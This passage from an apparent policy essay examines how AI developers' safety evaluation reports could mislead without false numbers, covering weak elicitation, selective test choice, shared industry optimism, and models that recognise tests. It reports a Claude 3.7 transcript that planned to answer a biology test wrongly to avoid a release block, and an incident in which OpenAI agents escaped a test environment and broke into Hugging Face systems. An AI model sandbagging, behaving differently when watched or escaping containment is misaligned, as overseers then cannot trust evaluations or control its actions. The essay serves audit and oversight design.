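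Breaks also appear in series that no single developer controls. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One of its four measures, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no change. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks recent training may have helped less with such tasks. A reader who saw only WeirdML and a developer's own improving scores might have wrongly suspected the developer of manipulation.

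The same cause can affect companies at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress, judging by Epoch AI's index, roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. On this account, both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If that is right, a break in one company's trend but not its rival's may reflect only the order in which they adopted a method.

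A more suspicious break is a dangerous-ability score that stops rising as it nears a threshold. Suppose a developer's last six models scored 50, 58, 66, 74, 76 and 77 per cent on a 200-question test, and its threshold is 80 per cent. The first four scores rise in steps of 8 points, so a straight line through them predicts 82 and 90 for the last two models. The reported scores are 6 and 13 points lower.

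But scores have to flatten out before they reach 100, so a straight line is the wrong prediction. The S-shaped curve that researchers use to put models on a common scale, fitted to the first four scores, predicts about 80 and 85. The shortfalls from those predictions are 4 and 8 points, with standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.5. The first shortfall could easily be chance. The second is harder to dismiss as chance, but the prediction is uncertain because it rests on only four earlier models.

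The case would be stronger if the model's scores on related tests without a threshold kept rising, or if the developer had cut the number of attempts just before the fifth model. It would be weaker if the developer had started removing dangerous material from the training data at that point. The six scores would be the same either way, so a reader would have to find out what changed between the fourth model and the fifth.

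## Misreporting that leaves no trace in the numbers, and what would reveal it

A developer can publish figures that are all accurate and fit every trend, and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how dangerous a model is. Outsiders then have no anomaly to ask about, such as a score that stops rising just below a threshold. There are at least four ways this can happen, and in one of them the developer misjudges the danger too.

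### Weak elicitation

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking exercises when testers give it good tools, a full day and several attempts at each. If they remove one of the tools, it solves 40. If they also halve the time, it solves 30, and if they also allow only one attempt, it solves 15. The company can give a sensible reason for each choice, such as cost or comparability with an earlier model. It reports the 15 and describes the method accurately, but the score doesn't show that the model could solve 60.

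The Libor counterpart is the submitter who believed his bank could borrow at anything from 5.30 to 5.33 per cent, a range of 3 basis points, and quoted whichever end suited the traders. In the hacking example, the highest defensible score is four times the lowest, so a developer has far more room to choose a favourable score without reporting anything false.

A full description of the method lets an expert judge how hard the testers tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Some reports have since become more detailed, but even a complete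 description doesn't show what a better attempt would have found.

### A convenient choice of tests

Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a threshold, and its developer can choose among five equally respectable biology tests, each with an even chance of scoring the model below that threshold. If the results are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one test will score it below, and the developer can report that one.

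A developer that runs all five tests and publishes one leaves the other four results in its files, where an auditor could find any that were above the line. But it may not need to run all five. If one test gave low scores for its last three models, the developer can run only that test again and have no unpublished results for an auditor to find. Choosing the tests in advance, normally a good safeguard, doesn't prevent this. Either someone else has to choose them, or the developer has to justify its choice to people who know the alternatives.

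Libor banks had less freedom because they all answered the same question, but each could choose what loan size to assume and which brokers to believe.

### The same optimism at every developer

The Libor parallel is lowballing by a whole panel, which comparing the banks' quotes with one another could not reveal.

AI developers can end up in the same position without any agreement, because none wants to report more alarming results than its rivals. They may also share an honest mistake, such as believing that a model that fails a short quiz on laboratory work couldn't help with the work itself. Adding more developers doesn't correct a shared error. Averaging five companies' scores with independent errors of about 10 points typically reduces the error to about 4.5 points, but if all five scores are 20 points too low, the average is also 20 points too low.

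An outside tester can break the pattern only by using different methods from the industry's. A tester who uses the industry's usual tools and number of attempts will probably get the same score.

### A model that recognises the test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) compares this with the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during the test. He looks for three things: a feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, an undisclosed change in behaviour when that feature is present, and a better test result because of the change.

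Volkswagen's engineers installed the software that lowered its cars' emissions during tests. In an AI model, similar behaviour can arise from training without anyone intending it and mislead the developer's own testers, a problem that had no counterpart in Libor.

The evidence that models can recognise tests is fairly strong. Ferrara cites a 2025 measurement by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from ordinary use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic found that treating the situation as a test affected a real choice in 43 per cent of one set of Mythos 5.2 transcripts. This is more worrying because it concerns behaviour as well as recognition.

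Recognising a test does not always make a model look better than it is. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reproduce an example from Claude 3.7 in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. The model had read that a high biology score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, it first planned to get some answers wrong, but then concluded that the situation was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers.

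Kovařík and colleagues also show how much recognition could matter. They imagine a coding model that has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. A misaligned model does so on 1 per cent of tasks, and the company releases the model only if it passes 1,000 tests. A misaligned model would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is very reassuring. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise count:

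| Tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 27% |
| 99% | 10 | 47% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

A record of 1,000 real passes loses little of its value here if the model recognised half the tests, because the other 500 are still plenty, but it is almost worthless if the model recognised nearly all of them.

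Running more tests of the same kind won't solve this. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring them on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test behaviour with records of its ordinary work. Ferrara also suggests changing one suspected cue at a time, such as the format of a question, while keeping the task the same. If the model's behaviour changes sharply, the cue probably matters. But a model that has learned to recognise this kind of probing could defeat it too.

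### What developers must keep, and who may read it

Regulators found the Libor traders' requests by reading the banks' messages. At an AI company, a comparable message might be a manager's note telling testers to give the model one attempt per exercise because ten would put it over a threshold. The score would be genuine, but the note would show why the company chose that method. Test logs could also reveal runs that nobody reported, or settings that someone changed after a high score.

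Existing rules cover some of this. Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers that sign the European code agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments. The EU's AI Office can ask for both. Neither set of rules specifically requires developers to keep staff messages about tests or logs of abandoned runs.

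Those are the records an investigator would most want. The developer should also keep the exact model version and settings it used in testing, because otherwise nobody can repeat a disputed run.

Publishing everything would be unwise, since biology transcripts could help an attacker and training details could help a competitor. The alternative is to let a few people read the records in confidence, but what they can learn and report depends on the terms of their access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact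 any non-public information from their report.

Staff who know that outsiders may read their messages can also talk in person, as some Libor traders did. But evaluations have to be run on a computer, and a record of the runs will remain if the company is required to keep the logs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access to systems that outsiders normally can't see. Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally.

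METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that the evaluation group ran in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members cannot hold shares in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

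The team's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what such access can add. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling was part of the company's threshold for AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the claim was less certain in the private version of the same document. The central estimate there was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

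The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it matched Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader would not have guessed how close the figure was to 2 or how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which no screen applied to the published report could have shown.

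Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Deeper access gave the later review better evidence, but Anthropic also kept more of that evidence from being published.

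OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details differ by assessor, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain:

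| Assessor | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Its findings, less any redactions; whether redactions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use within an agreed scope, for six people over four months | Reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts, for six weeks | Findings on released models only, less any redactions; which requests for access OpenAI refused |

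Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than nobody seeing them, but the committee might not act on them, just as the bankers' association did not act on warnings it received about Libor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards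 for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The missing messages are a serious gap for catching deliberate shading. Barclays' quotes and spreadsheets alone would not have revealed what the traders had asked for. An assessor who sees the transcripts of a weak test can tell that it was weak, but probably not whether anyone intended it to be. Knowing that the test was weak may be enough to protect the public.

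### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured how an auditor's success depends on three resources: access to a model's internal workings, the number of queries, and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different combinations of the three, and recorded how well each did. If two combinations worked equally well, an auditor could trade one resource for another. They tried three tasks:

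| Task | What the auditor examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small models | More queries and computing power |
| Detect a developer that passes off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small models | Access to internal layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies in a model's answers | 4 large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

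The task on swapped responses is the closest to misreporting. If a model only answers yes or no, a swapped answer looks like any other, but the model's internal activity contains more information about the specific input. This supports letting auditors look inside models when they suspect a developer has tampered with the evidence.

Extra access sometimes brought no improvement when the auditors faced kinds of lies they had not trained on, but more computing power still helped. The small models in the first two tasks are very different from those that leading companies sell, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over.

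The tasks didn't include weak elicitation, which would probably take a lot of computing power and time to detect. The experiments also left out logs and documents, although Goyal and colleagues say researchers could add them. So the results provide little evidence about the value of the records that exposed the banks.

### Rechecking a random sample

An auditor who can't check everything can check a random part, as long as the developer doesn't know which part in advance. The best evidence that this works comes from Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own.

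*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

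Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

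The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the rechecks and how much from the new way of choosing and paying auditors. It is still strong evidence that the changes work in combination.

If a developer reports 40 safety results and has shaded four of them, an auditor who rechecks eight at random will include at least one of the four about 61 per cent of the time. If the developer shaded only one, the chance is 20 per cent. In that case, the threat of a recheck deters shading only if the penalty is more than five times the gain. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000, far less than a major product launch is worth. Reputational damage might be a bigger deterrent.

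An AI recheck also has to do more than the ones in Gujarat, where technicians could measure the same chimney again. Rerunning a weak test with the developer's settings would only reproduce the result, so the auditor needs better tools, more attempts and fresh questions. This makes each recheck expensive, which is a good reason to recheck only a random sample.

### Scoring reports by their agreement

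Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. It scores each report by how much it has in common with other people's reports on the same thing, beyond what chance would produce.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Two testers separately examine whether a model can do each of 100 tasks. It can do half of them, and each tester judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Their score is how often they agree about the same task, minus how often their answers match when someone pairs up different tasks at random:

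| Testers' behaviour | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 82% | 50% | 32 |
| One hides half the successes it finds | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| One always reports failure | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both use the same weak method, which finds only the 25 easiest tasks | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5 |

When testers are scored on how well their reports agree, a tester who alone shades their results loses points. But two testers who use the same weak method score higher than two honest ones, even if they never conspired, because their reports match perfectly.

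Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested a more general version on AI-written text. They told some AI agents to summarise, translate or review documents faithfully, and others to distort them or make little effort. Another model then judged whether two texts came from the same source. The score was the share of same-source pairs it recognised, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejected, minus 1. If it recognised 80 per cent and rejected 90 per cent, the score would be 0.7.

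In nine of the ten sets of documents, the method ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair with a bad one 70 to 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In the tenth, reviews of scientific papers, the figure was only 54 per cent. When the researchers added distracting patterns, such as odd capital letters, the method held up better than asking a model directly which text was better. The results are useful for checking AI-written text, but the experiment did not involve companies reporting on their own products.

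Peer prediction's mathematical guarantee covers an agent that alters its own report without coordinating with others, but not a panel whose members misreport together. The method also rewards reports for being informative, even if they are inaccurate. A bank that always quoted exactly 20 basis points too low would lose nothing, because its quotes would still rise and fall with everyone else's. Peer prediction would therefore have missed the steady underreporting that distorted Libor most in the crisis.

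A more basic difficulty for AI is that each developer reports on a different model. To use peer prediction, several testers would have to examine the same model, preferably with methods they had developed separately. The outside testers' own scores would then be more useful than how closely the testers agreed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most plans for outside checking let the developer choose its auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to American proposals under which governments would license private organisations to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Connecticut has already created a pilot programme that can approve up to five of them. In these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the auditor,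 which gives the auditor a reason not to be too strict. Auditing of factories in Gujarat has turned out badly under this kind of arrangement.

Anthropic accepts part of the objection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, and METR takes none for its risk assessments, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that relies on being invited back may still hesitate to embarrass its host. Assigning evaluators at random from a central pool would remove that worry, but the pool would be small because few groups have the skills.

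The alternative in the AI Frontiers essay is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, while an auditor who makes the same mistake may lose nothing. If the insurer puts a developer's yearly chance of causing a $500 million loss at 1 per cent, and the true chance is 2 per cent, it undercharges by $5 million a year. The insurer could demand test records and charge more if the developer refused. LawAI adds that an insurer covering many houses gains more from fire safety than any one owner does, because fires spread. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

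Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough for insurers to pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and that many are excluding AI from their policies. It recommends a national database of incidents and government support for catastrophes too large for private insurers. That support would weaken insurers' incentive to guard against the largest disasters, since an insurer liable for at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Insurers may also keep what they learn to themselves, so a developer could pay a higher premium while the public still saw the same reassuring scores.
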